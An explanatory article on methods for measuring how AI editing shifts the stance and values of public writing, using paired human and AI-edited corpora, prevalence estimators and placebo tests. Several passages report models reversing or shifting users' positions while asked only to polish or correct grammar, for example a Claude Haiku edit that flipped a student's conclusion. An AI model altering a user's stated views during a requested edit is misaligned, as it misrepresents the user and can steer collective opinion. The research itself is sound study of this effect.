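# Building AI-modified reference corpora for estimating stance and value shifts

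## What is an AI-modified reference corpus?

An AI-modified reference corpus is a set of texts that language models have revised or drafted from human originals, with a record of the model and instruction used for each. A large share of public writing now passes through chatbots and built-in writing assistants, and researchers use the corpus as a baseline for estimating whether this has changed the opinions and values expressed in that writing.

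AI writes or edits enough text for any resulting shift in stance or values to matter. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of the pages a web crawler can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) puts the share among open-access biomedical papers at 89 percent by the end of 2025. Neither estimate measures whether AI changed the stance or values expressed in the text, or in which direction.

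A post published today exists in only one version. If its author used a chatbot, there is no unassisted version to compare it with. Comparing AI-assisted texts with unassisted ones from the same month doesn't solve this, because people who use AI differ from people who don't. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) found more AI-modified text in peer reviews submitted close to the deadline and in reviews whose writers reported low confidence. If hurried reviewers are also harsher, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute their harshness to AI.

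Another option is to extrapolate from the past, which works fairly well for vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a line to the frequency of individual words in 2018–2022 and extended it. The line predicted that 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025 would contain the word "these"; the actual figure was 50 percent. But the frequency of common words changes slowly, whereas opinion on abortion or gun control can shift sharply within a week of a court ruling or a shooting. A line fitted to data through 2022 could not predict such a shift.

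Researchers take something a person wrote before chatbots were common, have a model edit it, and compare the two versions. Liang and colleagues had already built matching human and AI corpora to count AI-modified sentences. Their main AI corpus consisted of new reviews that a model wrote from the paper under review. Such reviews are enough to learn which words the model uses unusually often, but measuring a change of opinion requires the original and edited versions of the same text.

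### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose somebody posted the first line of this table in 2019. The post, the edits and the scores are all invented.

| Version | Text | Stance score |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | Not a gun hater, but yeah, I guess they should run a check on you before you buy one. | 0.66 |
| Polished | I'm not against guns, but I think sellers should run a background check before you buy one. | 0.71 |
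| Rewritten to be more engaging | Owning a gun is a right. Keeping our neighbors safe is a duty. Background checks do both! | 0.86 |
| Drafted from the main claim | Background checks save lives. It's time to require one for every gun sale. | 0.97 |

The *human original* is the text before any AI touched it. *Stance* is the position a text takes on a named target, here gun control, scored from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The *scorer* produces this number and can be a trained classifier, a word list, or a language model acting as judge. Subtracting the original's score from each edited version's score gives +0.05 for the polished post, +0.20 for the rewritten one, and +0.31 for the draft. The *paired shift*, written δ, is the average of such differences over many texts.

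A *value* is broader than a stance: it is a general priority that a text expresses, such as fairness or loyalty. The rewritten post adds a duty to the neighbors that the original never mentioned, so its value score could change even if its stance stayed the same. A common list of values comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological model whose five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A published word list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, links each foundation to vocabulary. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning about hate speech, uses the theory for its annotations. It also reports a warning from earlier research that people's moral words track their moral concerns better for some foundations than for others. A value score is therefore a better guide to the text than to its author.

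Rewriting can disturb that link further. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compares the correlations between word categories and the five foundations before and after Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 rewrote the texts. Paired texts can therefore be used for more than comparing average scores.

The three edited rows of the table differ in what the model was asked to do. An *editing condition* is one combination of model version, instruction, depth of editing and sampling settings (the settings that control how random the output is). A measured shift means little unless the condition is recorded with it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models rewrite personal narratives, asks whether the observed changes come from rewriting in general or from the wording of one prompt. The same problem affects estimates of how much text is AI-generated. Holzwarth and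 colleagues point to two research groups that estimated AI use in the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35 percent and 18 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the gap to the prompts and models each group used to generate its texts.

A condition's *stance signature* is the pattern of stance shifts it produces across several topics. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had Google's small open model gemma-3-12b-it improve social media posts on six topics. The edits moved the posts toward "in favor" on five topics, including feminism and abortion, and toward "against" on atheism.

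### From originals to an estimate

The same study makes a good walk-through, because it covers nearly every step.

An AI-modified reference corpus starts with original texts. Tsirtsis and colleagues took theirs from two existing datasets. One contains single-sentence arguments on eight topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms, and the other contains Twitter posts on six targets, such as climate change and Donald Trump. Both have stance labels, so the team could draw up to 200 posts from each side of a topic. This balance matters because a post that already scores 0.95 has almost no room to rise, and a sample full of such posts would hide an upward shift.

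The team had nine models from five families draft posts from arguments and improve existing posts. Each task had three prompt wordings. For improvement, the prompts asked the model to improve the post, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version. A standing instruction told every model to keep the user's voice and meaning, so any shift occurred despite this instruction. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the team ran each wording five times. One post therefore yields 15 edited versions per model, or 135 across all nine.

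Some of those outputs are refusals, because the datasets include offensive posts that models sometimes won't edit. A scorer will still return a number for a refusal message, so the team had a large Llama model check every output twice and discarded any output flagged in either check. On the improvement task, the refusal rate ranged from 0.32 percent for one Qwen model to 8.89 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. At 9 percent, it would be worth checking which posts were discarded, since offensive posts probably aren't evenly split between the two sides of a topic.

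It is harder to decide whether to include edits that reverse a post's stance. One Twitter user mocked the alarm over cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model's improved version kept the alarm, removed the mockery and ended with a hashtag for climate action. The score rose from 0.207 to 0.974. Tsirtsis and colleagues left such flips out of their main analysis because, they reasoned, hardly anyone would publish a post that contradicts their own view. That is a reasonable guess about users, but the filter removes the largest shifts, so the remaining average probably understates the model's effect. With gemma-3-12b-it, 61 percent of the posts against feminism flipped, compared with under 1 percent of the posts in favor. The researchers repeated the analysis with the flips included and found the same overall pattern.

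Next, the same scorer rates both versions. In this study, the scorer is a weighted vote of five classifiers, each of which checks whether a text is closer to the typical "in favor" or "against" text. If the scorer scores every text 0.1 too high, subtracting one version's score from the other's removes the error. But an error that occurs only with AI-styled prose would remain after the subtraction and look exactly like a shift in opinion.

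With n pairs, original scores xᵢ and edited scores yᵢ, the paired shift is

δ = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ).

Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the average with a regression that accounts for repeated measurements of each original post and each prompt wording, because fifteen edits of the same post are not independent. The regression also includes which side the original post took.

People also change their texts when they revise, so part of δ might come from revision of any kind. A *human-revision control* addresses this. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars. Each student had written a draft, received an expert's comments and revised. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three commercial models, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's.

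In the last step, researchers move from the corpus to the population. In the simplest case, they multiply δ by the *prevalence* α, the share of the population's texts that AI has modified, to get the *population-level value shift*.

### Why the originals stop at November 2022

Most researchers in this field treat text from before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as human-written. This cutoff is a convention, since text generators existed earlier, but good evidence supports it.

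Liang and colleagues estimated that 1.6 percent of the text in reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, was AI-modified just before the release, and 10.6 percent a year later. On the wider web, Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with AI text grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, then by 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points since. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) estimates that websites consisting mostly of machine-generated text make up 2.0 percent of the sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 and 25.0 percent of those from the first half of 2025. The timing is similar in news, where *Echoes of Automation* (2025), which combines three AI detectors, dates the rise to the last quarter of 2022.

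The amount of machine text from before the cutoff is less certain than these numbers suggest. For the three conferences with earlier data, Liang and colleagues estimated between 1.6 and 2.4 percent before ChatGPT, which is about the size of their method's error, so the true figure could be zero. The early values in Visokay and colleagues are near zero partly because they used the old crawls to estimate their detectors' false-positive rates, assuming those crawls held little AI text. I'd put more weight on the timing of the jump than on the exact level before it.

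The exact level of contamination hardly matters in a paired design. Suppose the true shift is 0.10 and 2 percent of the supposedly human originals are machine-written. In a bad case, those texts already lean as far as the model would push them, so editing doesn't shift them. The measured shift is then 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, and a difference of 0.002 is too small to change a conclusion.

Misdating the original texts can do real damage. The date that matters is when a text was written, and an old website may contain recent text. *DeGenTWeb* examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after the release of ChatGPT. On 14 percent of them, the newer pages scored clearly more machine-like than the older ones. A researcher who chose originals by the age of the site would include a lot of recent AI text.

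Researchers don't need the cut-off if they have both versions written for the study. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. A model then produced its own paragraph from the writer's rating, bullet points or full text, and the writer could edit the result. Readers who weren't told which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated those paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. This method captures current topics and real users, but it requires thousands of paid participants, whereas using a model to rewrite archived texts can produce hundreds of thousands of pairs.

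### Stated opinions, edits and population change

Readers may take the claim that a language model "is biased" on a topic to mean any of several findings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the opinions that models state when asked. They told each model to write a statement about a topic and scored the answer. This method gives the models no human text that they could distort.

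A reference corpus directly measures what a model does to another person's text. The model's stated opinions predict its editing bias only moderately, and it can alter an argument without anyone asking its opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a student who concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku for a grammar edit, it reversed the conclusion, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

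Estimating how much a population's writing has changed requires more than the corpus. It also requires knowing how many texts AI has modified and which kinds of editing people actually ask for. Even then, the estimate would miss effects that don't come from editing. In a 100-person trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who let a chatbot write much of their essay on whether money leads to happiness took a neutral position 69 percent more often than people who had no chatbot. These heavy users chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the people in the two groups. But they used it while they were still working out what to say, so there was no finished original for a model to distort.

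People who read AI-edited posts may also change their minds and then write something different without AI help. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated this on a real Twitter network, with 60 percent of users using AI to edit their posts. In the most extreme setting, the long-run shift in average opinion was 8.9 times the initial push. The simulation relied on assumed levels of stubbornness, and nobody has observed this result in a real population. Still, α times δ covers only the direct effect of editing, and the unassisted posts in the same feed may have shifted as well.

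## How does the corpus yield a population estimate?

An AI-modified reference corpus can supply both α and δ, the two values to be multiplied. The method for α came first, from a study unrelated to opinions. In 2024, Liang and colleagues published an estimator for how much of the text in conference peer reviews ChatGPT had written or substantially changed. Later studies of scientific papers, press releases and job postings build on it.

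### Estimating α from word frequencies

Counting the sentences that an AI detector flags gave poor estimates of α when Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures with a known share of AI sentences. One detector, RADAR, labeled 99 percent of the sentences as AI whether the true share was 0 or 25 percent. Another, Deepfake Text Detect, labeled almost none of them as AI. A classifier that the team trained on reviews did better, but it found only 18.8 percent when the true share was 25 percent.

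Their own estimator doesn't classify any sentence. It works from how often words appear, and a single word is enough to show the idea. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 6 percent of AI sentences, and 2 percent of the sentences in this year's reviews (invented numbers). If a share α of this year's sentences comes from AI, then

0.02 = (1 − α) × 0.01 + α × 0.06,

which gives α = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20.

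One word is not much to rely on, since "commendable" might come into fashion for reasons unrelated to AI. Liang and colleagues therefore used every adjective except technical terms:

1. They collected about 40,000 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 ICLR conferences as the human corpus.
2. They gave GPT-4 the text of papers with instructions for reviewing them, and its reviews became the AI corpus.
3. For each adjective t, they calculated p(t), the share of human sentences that contain it, and q(t), the share of AI sentences that do.
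4. From these shares, they calculated how probable each sentence in the target reviews would be as human writing, P(x), and as AI writing, Q(x).
5. They searched for the α that makes the target reviews as a whole most probable.

The calculation in step 4 multiplies the probabilities of the adjectives that a sentence contains by those of the adjectives it lacks:

P(x) = ∏ p(t) over adjectives in x × ∏ (1 − p(t)) over adjectives not in x.

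Q(x) has the same form with q(t). Step 5 is a maximum likelihood estimate. It treats the target as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, and finds the α that maximizes

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, rearrange this sum to make it easier to follow. Each sentence contributes log[1 + α(r − 1)], which depends on the sentence only through the ratio r = Q(x)/P(x). A sentence full of words that GPT-4 overuses has a high r and raises the estimate. A sentence with r below 1 lowers it, and one with r close to 1 barely changes it.

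The formula assumes that adjectives appear independently of each other, which is false, since a reviewer who writes "novel" is probably more likely to write "interesting" too. Liang and colleagues list such simplifications among their sources of error. Running the estimator on text with a known α tests whether it still returns the right value in practice.

### Checking the estimator against known mixtures

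For this test, the team mixed pre-ChatGPT reviews with AI-generated ones in fixed proportions. They did this for ICLR 2023 and two conferences that were not in the training data, NeurIPS (another large machine-learning conference) and CoRL (a smaller one on robot learning).

| True AI share | Estimate, ICLR 2023 | Estimate, NeurIPS 2022 | Estimate, CoRL 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
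| 5% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

The error never exceeds 2.4 percentage points, but the estimates are too high when there is little AI text and too low when there is more. This makes little difference at the levels Liang and colleagues found in real reviews. Fitting a straight line to the ICLR results and using it to correct their estimate of 10.6 percent for ICLR 2024 gives about 10.2 percent. But they tested nothing above 25 percent, so the table is a poor guide for writing in which most texts are AI-assisted.

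The choice of words makes a larger difference on real reviews than in the tests on known mixtures. For EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, the estimate was 16.9 percent with adjectives, 11.7 percent with adverbs, 20.6 percent with verbs and 25.5 percent with nouns. In the tests, all four versions were within 6 percentage points of the truth. Liang and colleagues sensibly preferred adjectives because they gave the most stable results, but a spread of 14 points on the same reviews suggests that the tests understate the uncertainty.

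The published margin for that 16.9 percent is only ±0.5 points because it covers sampling error alone. Liang and colleagues prove that if P and Q are exactly right, sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences. Collecting more reviews does not correct a wrong Q. When the team built Q from GPT-3.5 reviews and tested it on GPT-4 reviews, the estimates were up to 5.4 points too high. When they kept GPT-4 but changed the prompt, the error reached 3.9 points.

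Two further tests show what kind of AI use the estimator detects. In one, ChatGPT only proofread human reviews for grammar and typos. The estimate for ICLR rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, even though ChatGPT had checked every sentence. In the other, a model condensed human reviews into outlines and then expanded the outlines into full reviews. With a true share of 25 percent, the estimates ranged from 20.5 to 22.7 percent. This α is therefore roughly the share of text that AI has substantially rewritten or drafted, and proofread text barely counts toward it.

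That cutoff is reasonable for a study of peer reviewing but less so for a study of opinions, because a grammar edit can occasionally reverse a conclusion, as it did in the student essay on self-driving cars. Such an edit would change the average stance without noticeably increasing α.

### From generated texts to rewritten ones

A review that GPT-4 writes from scratch can differ from a human review in both content and wording, and both differences end up in Q. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces writing from scratch with two-step rewriting. The model reduces a human passage to an outline and then expands the outline into full text, much as in the earlier test. Each AI text then covers the same content as a human original, so more of the difference between P and Q comes from the model's phrasing.

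They fitted this version on papers from 2020 and tested it on papers from January to November 2022, so the test allowed for at least a year of ordinary change in scientific writing. The error stayed under 3.5 percentage points whether they used adjectives, adverbs, verbs or the full vocabulary. By September 2024, an estimated 22.5 percent of sentences in computer-science abstracts and 7.7 percent in mathematics abstracts were AI-modified.

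Wu and Yao also used a two-step procedure, with GPT-4o-mini rephrasing journal abstracts from 2020. Their *placebo test* applied the estimator to texts from before ChatGPT, where the true AI effect is zero. On publications from 2021, it returned an average α of 0.044. This false estimate was much higher for some groups of authors than others, unless the reference texts came from the same country and field. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, extended the method to consumer complaints, job postings, and corporate and United Nations press releases, and validated it separately for each. On the corporate press releases, the error was under 3.3 points.

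It is also possible to estimate α without any AI corpus. Holzwarth and colleagues start from the same one-word equation and take the human frequency from their extrapolated trend. They leave the AI frequency unknown and use the fact that it cannot exceed 100 percent. For the word "these", with 33 percent expected and 50 percent observed, this gives

α ≥ (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25.

Groups of words give a tighter bound, because almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one word from a large enough group. In simulations where the true value was known, the estimate was always within 0.02 of it. This approach doesn't require guessing which model and prompt people used. But it uses no edited texts, so it cannot estimate δ.

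Both approaches assume that people who write without AI still use words roughly as they did before ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues point to evidence that some people have begun to copy AI vocabulary in speech and others deliberately avoid it. They think these effects are smaller and slower than those of direct AI editing. That seems likely for now, but it gets harder to defend each year.

### Adding stance

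The human baseline for stance may change over time. If posts about gun control have become more favorable, AI may have edited them in that direction, or people may have changed their minds, so a useful equation has to account for both.

Take every text published this year. Let Yᵢ be the stance score of text i as published, and let Yᵢ⁰ be the score it would have had if its author had published it without AI editing. If AI didn't modify the text, the two scores are equal. If AI did, the difference between them is the effect of the edit. Averaging over all texts gives

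average Y = average Y⁰ + α × (average of Y − Y⁰ among AI-modified texts).

The last bracket is δ. Subtracting the average score from before ChatGPT from both sides gives

observed change = αδ + (average Y⁰ now − average before ChatGPT).

The final bracketed term is the change that would have occurred without AI edits. The equation is true by definition if δ is the average effect on the texts AI actually modified, which statisticians call the average treatment effect on the treated. Nobody can measure this effect directly because the unedited versions of those texts are missing, so researchers substitute the δ from their corpus.

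Here is an invented example on the scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Posts about gun control averaged 0.52 before ChatGPT and average 0.55 now. AI has modified 20 percent of current posts, and its edits raise the scores of those posts by 0.06 on average.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | 0.55 − 0.52 | 0.030 |
| Due to AI editing | 0.20 × 0.06 | 0.012 |
| Due to other causes | 0.030 − 0.012 | 0.018 |

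AI editing accounts for two fifths of the change. The other 0.018 could come from people changing their minds, from different people posting, or from a news event.

The 0.012 does not depend on the observed change. If the average had stayed at 0.52, AI editing would still have raised it by 0.012, and other causes would have lowered it by the same amount. The trend, whether flat or steep, is therefore not evidence of how large an effect AI editing had.

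The 0.018 can also include the indirect effect of AI on people who read edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which every user relies on the same AI. Each edit moves an opinion x a fixed fraction s of the way toward the AI's neutral point ν, so the direct shift is s(ν − x). Users are equally stubborn, giving weight λ to their original opinion and the rest to the posts they see. If everyone also exerts as much influence as they receive, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the average direct shift on users' original opinions times

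(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)s).

With λ = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the multiplier is about 1.6, so we can't conclude from the subtraction that the whole 0.018 is change unrelated to AI.

An average can also hide a change in the spread of opinions. If AI moves one post from 0.2 to 0.5 and another from 0.8 to 0.5, δ is zero even though both posts have lost their writers' positions. This is a realistic concern because, in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy chatbot users wrote neutral essays more often than people without a chatbot. Reporting only αδ would miss such flattening, so it helps to compare the full distribution of scores before and after editing.

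### Matching δ to the texts that α counts

Suppose the 20 percent of AI-modified posts consists of two groups. Polished posts make up 15 percent of all posts and shift by 0.02, while posts that AI drafted from a short argument make up 5 percent and shift by 0.18. The total effect is

0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.012,

the same as before, since the average δ across the two groups is 0.06. A researcher whose corpus contained only polished posts would calculate 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004. One whose corpus contained only drafts would get 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036, which is more than the entire observed change. Both would have a correct α and an accurately measured δ, but for the wrong mix of editing.

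The reverse mistake is also possible. If the estimator fails to detect the polished posts, as Liang and colleagues' version fails to detect proofreading, it returns an α near 0.05. Multiplying that by the overall δ of 0.06 gives 0.003, a quarter of the true effect. Multiplying it by the δ for drafts gives 0.009, which is the correct contribution from the drafted posts but omits the contribution from the polished ones.

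α and δ must also be measured in the same unit. Liang and colleagues' main estimates count sentences, whereas stance studies usually score whole posts. If AI rewrote half the sentences in 40 percent of posts, α is 0.20 by sentence and 0.40 by post. Combining 0.40 with a δ from fully rewritten posts would give roughly twice the correct estimate, assuming the shift grows in proportion to the amount rewritten. The gap can be large in practice. For December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI use in 54 percent of Methods sections, but only 32 percent of random 255-word passages from those sections.

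Two-step rewriting makes this matching easier because one corpus can provide both α and δ. The rewritten texts provide the word frequencies for Q, which determine α, and scoring each text against its human original gives δ. Both numbers then refer to the same model, instruction and depth of editing. However, a badly chosen prompt affects both, so their errors are correlated.

### What the estimate assumes

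Even with matching units and a correct formula, three assumptions remain.

- The corpus resembles real AI-assisted texts.
- The scorer treats human and AI-edited versions alike.
- The texts of people who use AI react to editing like the sampled originals.

People often revise what a chatbot gives them, which is the main reason the corpus might not resemble real texts. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) suggests that native English speakers may use AI as often as others but be better at noticing and removing its unnatural style words. A word-based estimate of α would then be too low for them. The effect on δ is less clear, because someone who deletes "pivotal" from a post might also restore a hedge that the model removed, or might leave the stronger claim in place. Researchers cannot distinguish between these cases using a corpus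 of unrevised model output.

If the scorer rates AI-styled prose 0.02 too high regardless of the opinion expressed, the true δ in the invented example would be 0.04, and AI editing would account for 0.008 instead of 0.012.

The third assumption fails if AI users start with different opinions from the writers in the sample, even if the model edits everyone's text by the same rule. In the simple editing model from Tsirtsis and colleagues, each edit moves a post part of the way toward the AI's neutral point. Suppose that point is 0.8 and each edit moves a post a fifth of the way there. Posts that average 0.5, as in a sample balanced between the two sides, shift by 0.06. If AI users' posts average 0.7, they shift by only 0.02. With α still at 0.20, the contribution of AI editing falls from 0.012 to 0.004. If AI users' posts averaged 0.9, editing would lower them by 0.02.

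Knowing which texts AI modified would help, because researchers could then look up what their authors wrote before ChatGPT. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) uses word frequencies to identify individual abstracts that are probably AI-assisted. This requires classifying single texts, a problem Liang and colleagues designed their estimator to avoid. Labeling errors would also matter more here than they do for α. If the detector mislabels a certain human style as AI, the sample of supposed AI users will contain too many people who write that way and will overrepresent whatever opinions they tend to hold.

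## Which human texts should be used?

The best originals are close to what AI users would write today without help. They are the same kind of text as the texts under study, come from the same countries, cover the same topics, and have a similar length and mix of opinions. A mismatch distorts α because a style that was always common in one group can be mistaken for chatbot writing, and it distorts δ because the same instruction shifts some texts more than others.

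### Old differences in style can look like AI use

Wu and Yao measured the damage to α on scientific abstracts. They sorted journal publications by 18 countries or groups of countries and 13 fields, and drew up to 2,000 publications from 2020 for each of the 234 combinations. They used a single prompt to have GPT-4o-mini do the two-step rewriting of each abstract and check that the meaning was preserved.

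From these pairs they built two kinds of baseline, and then ran the placebo test on publications from 2021 with each. The pooled baseline takes its human and AI word frequencies from all the groups. A group-specific baseline takes them from one group, so it compares Japanese chemists, for example, only with other Japanese chemists.

The pooled baseline produced the average false α of 0.044, but false α varied widely between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.052. It was at most 0.01 for Russia but about 0.09 for the United States. It stayed below 0.01 in the mathematical and physical sciences but reached 0.17 both in economics and management and in the arts, humanities and education. Multiplying 0.17 by the invented δ of 0.06 from the gun-control example gives an apparent AI-driven shift in opinion of 0.010 in a year when nobody had ChatGPT, nearly as large as the real effect of 0.012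 in that example.

To rule out chance, Wu and Yao shuffled the country and field labels 300 times and repeated the estimate. The long tail of high values disappeared, so it came from real differences in how people write. For the 20 words most typical of the rephrased abstracts, such as "notably" and "alongside", about 20 percent of the variation lay between fields and 80 percent between countries within a field, so matching texts on discipline alone would leave most of the variation.

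The group-specific baselines cut the standard deviation to 0.016, but the mean stayed at 4 to 5 percent. Wu and Yao explain that human writers will always use some of the words that later became typical of chatbots. This can't fully explain the result, because a matched baseline already includes how often humans use those words. If the baseline described human sentences perfectly, α would be close to zero in a large sample.

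A more likely cause is the assumption that words appear independently. Suppose two words each appear in 1 percent of human sentences and 5 percent of AI sentences (invented numbers). If the words were independent, 1 human sentence in 10,000 would contain both. If people who use one tend to use the other, it might be 1 in 200. The estimator treats each of these sentences as 25 times more probable under AI writing, so it returns an α of about 0.06 for purely human text, even though each word's frequency is correct. Changes in style between 2020 and 2021 could add to this error, and α can't go below zero to offset it. The shuffled data are consistent with this explanation, since shuffled groups match the pooled baseline by construction and their estimates still centered near 0.035.

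For publications from 2025, the pooled baseline overestimated AI use most in the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-dominant countries, and less so in China and in Northern and Central Europe. It underestimated AI use in Russia, Brazil, Japan and Eastern Europe. Among fields, the estimates were too high for economics and management, psychology, computer science, and the arts, humanities and education, and too low for the mathematical, physical, biomedical and agricultural sciences. These errors are relative because Wu and Yao subtracted the average gap between the two baselines before comparing groups, so the results don't show whether pooled estimates are too high overall. Wu and Yao also don't claim that their own baselines are free of bias.

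Finer matching also reduces the usable data. Wu and Yao reported only groups with more than 2,000 test publications on average, because smaller ones gave noisier results. Rarer words also become unusable in some groups. "Notably" was common enough to use in 219 of the 234 groups, but "fostering" in only 111.

### Genre and length

Journal abstracts are all the same kind of text, but social media text varies even within one site. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used an AI detector to score Reddit text from before ChatGPT. Human posts averaged −0.112 and human comments −0.236, a gap of 0.124. The largest unadjusted shift that the study attributed to the ChatGPT period was 0.123. A researcher who used old comments as the baseline for new posts could have found a shift of that size even if no AI was involved.

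Post length also affects the estimated shifts, though less evenly. When the study kept each community's mix of post lengths as it was before ChatGPT, the largest shift rose from 0.123 to 0.154, while the other two barely changed.

For α, a missing genre may do more harm than a missing topic. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested a detector for machine-written Russian on kinds of text missing from its training. The detector wrongly flagged 31 percent of human texts when the missing genre was web copy written for search engines, 9 percent when it was prose, and 4 percent when the training lacked a topic instead of a genre. Error rates from a standard benchmark are therefore a poor guide to a new population. Visokay and colleagues set their detectors to flag 1 percent of human texts on a benchmark, but the detectors flagged more than that on old web pages from the study's population.

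### The mix of opinions

A corpus balanced between the two sides of a topic is good for measuring how each side shifts, but real populations are rarely balanced. The solution is to calculate δ separately for each group of texts g and weight it by w, that group's share of the AI-modified texts in the population:

δ = Σ w(g) × δ(g).

Suppose editing raises the stance scores of posts against gun control by 0.10 and those of posts in favor by 0.02 (invented numbers). A corpus with equal numbers of each gives an average shift of 0.06. If 80 percent of AI-modified posts are in favor, the correct average is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. The same weighting works for genre, country or length, as long as the corpus contains enough texts of each kind.

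Weighting cannot restore texts that the corpus never included. Tsirtsis and colleagues sampled only posts labeled "in favor" or "against", so neutral posts are missing. They also kept only posts that their scorer had classified correctly, which excluded about 18 percent of posts on feminism. The excluded posts are probably the ironic, hedged or muddled ones, whose meaning a model can most easily change. Keeping them would make the scores noisier, but the corpus would look more like a real feed.

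### Topics that have changed since 2022

Even the newest originals from before ChatGPT are now almost four years old, and they become outdated fastest on the topics that stance researchers care about. *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* (2026) tracked how the content of Reddit topics changed over time. Politics and conspiracy theories changed most, while food and music hardly changed.

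Classifiers trained on old posts can do worse on newer ones. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024), hate-speech classifiers lost an average of 4.5 points on posts from a later period than their training data, while sentiment classifiers lost nothing. The paper suggests that the loss is larger for tasks that depend more on particular people and events. Stance depends heavily on both. For example, two of the six targets in the Twitter dataset that Tsirtsis and colleagues used are Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and people now argue about Trump in terms that don't appear in posts from 2016.

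Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the latest originals that predate ChatGPT and by preferring general arguments to comments on the news. They can also measure it with a placebo test, which repeats the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out earlier. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) used false release dates in January of each year from 2018 to 2021. Many of them produced changes in the same direction as the real date, a sign, according to the paper, that scientific prose was already drifting. The real date still produced the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons.

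A test with a pretend release date should use only data from before the real release in November 2022. Otherwise the jump after the real release affects the estimate for the pretend date, and the effect grows as the pretend date gets closer to the real one. The study's estimates do rise as the date gets later. For em dashes, the change in yearly trend is 0.47 at the 2018 date, 1.18 at the 2021 date and 2.35 at the real date. Some of the apparent drift could therefore come from the jump after the real release.

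*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, found no drift. Its pretend date produced a change of 0.13 percentage points (confidence interval −0.33 to 0.58). The study also checked sections that few authors would bother to polish, such as data-availability statements, where em-dash frequency went from 0.000 to 0.003 percent. If the rise elsewhere had come from a change in who was posting preprints, it should have appeared in these statements too.

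A placebo test must use the same settings as the main analysis. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, and both rarely labeled one as AI. But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels also counted as AI use and the confidence threshold was lowered. Studies of AI-edited text need the "mixed" label, so the low false-positive rate for the fully AI-written label doesn't apply to them.

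### Originals the model has already seen

One problem with the 2022 cutoff is that any public text from before then may be in the training data of the model that edits it, whereas a real user's draft is new to the model. *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL* (2024) raises this concern about the 2016 Twitter dataset, because a model that had memorized the dataset would seem better at detecting stance than it is.

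Exposure can also change what a model writes. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) asked models to write about various events and looked for passages that also appear on the web. The overlap was almost twice as high for events covered by the training data as for later ones. The models were writing from scratch, so this result applies more to AI drafts than to light edits. In a reference corpus, a model might reuse wording from its training data instead of its usual phrasing, and it is hard to say whether that would raise or lower δ.

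The best check is to have people write new texts on the same topics without AI and compare the two values of δ. Old texts that were never public also help. An archive of college admissions essays, for example, is less likely to be in a training set than a collection of tweets.

### Refusals

Refusal rates depend on both the model and the texts it is asked to edit. In the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b refused about 9 percent of the Twitter posts but only 1.11 percent of the single-sentence arguments. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite toxic posts in inoffensive language, partly because it refused less often than GPT-4o, but some posts still triggered safety responses. If models refuse different posts, differences in their average shifts may partly reflect differences in the originals they edited. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the models only on posts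 that all of them edited.

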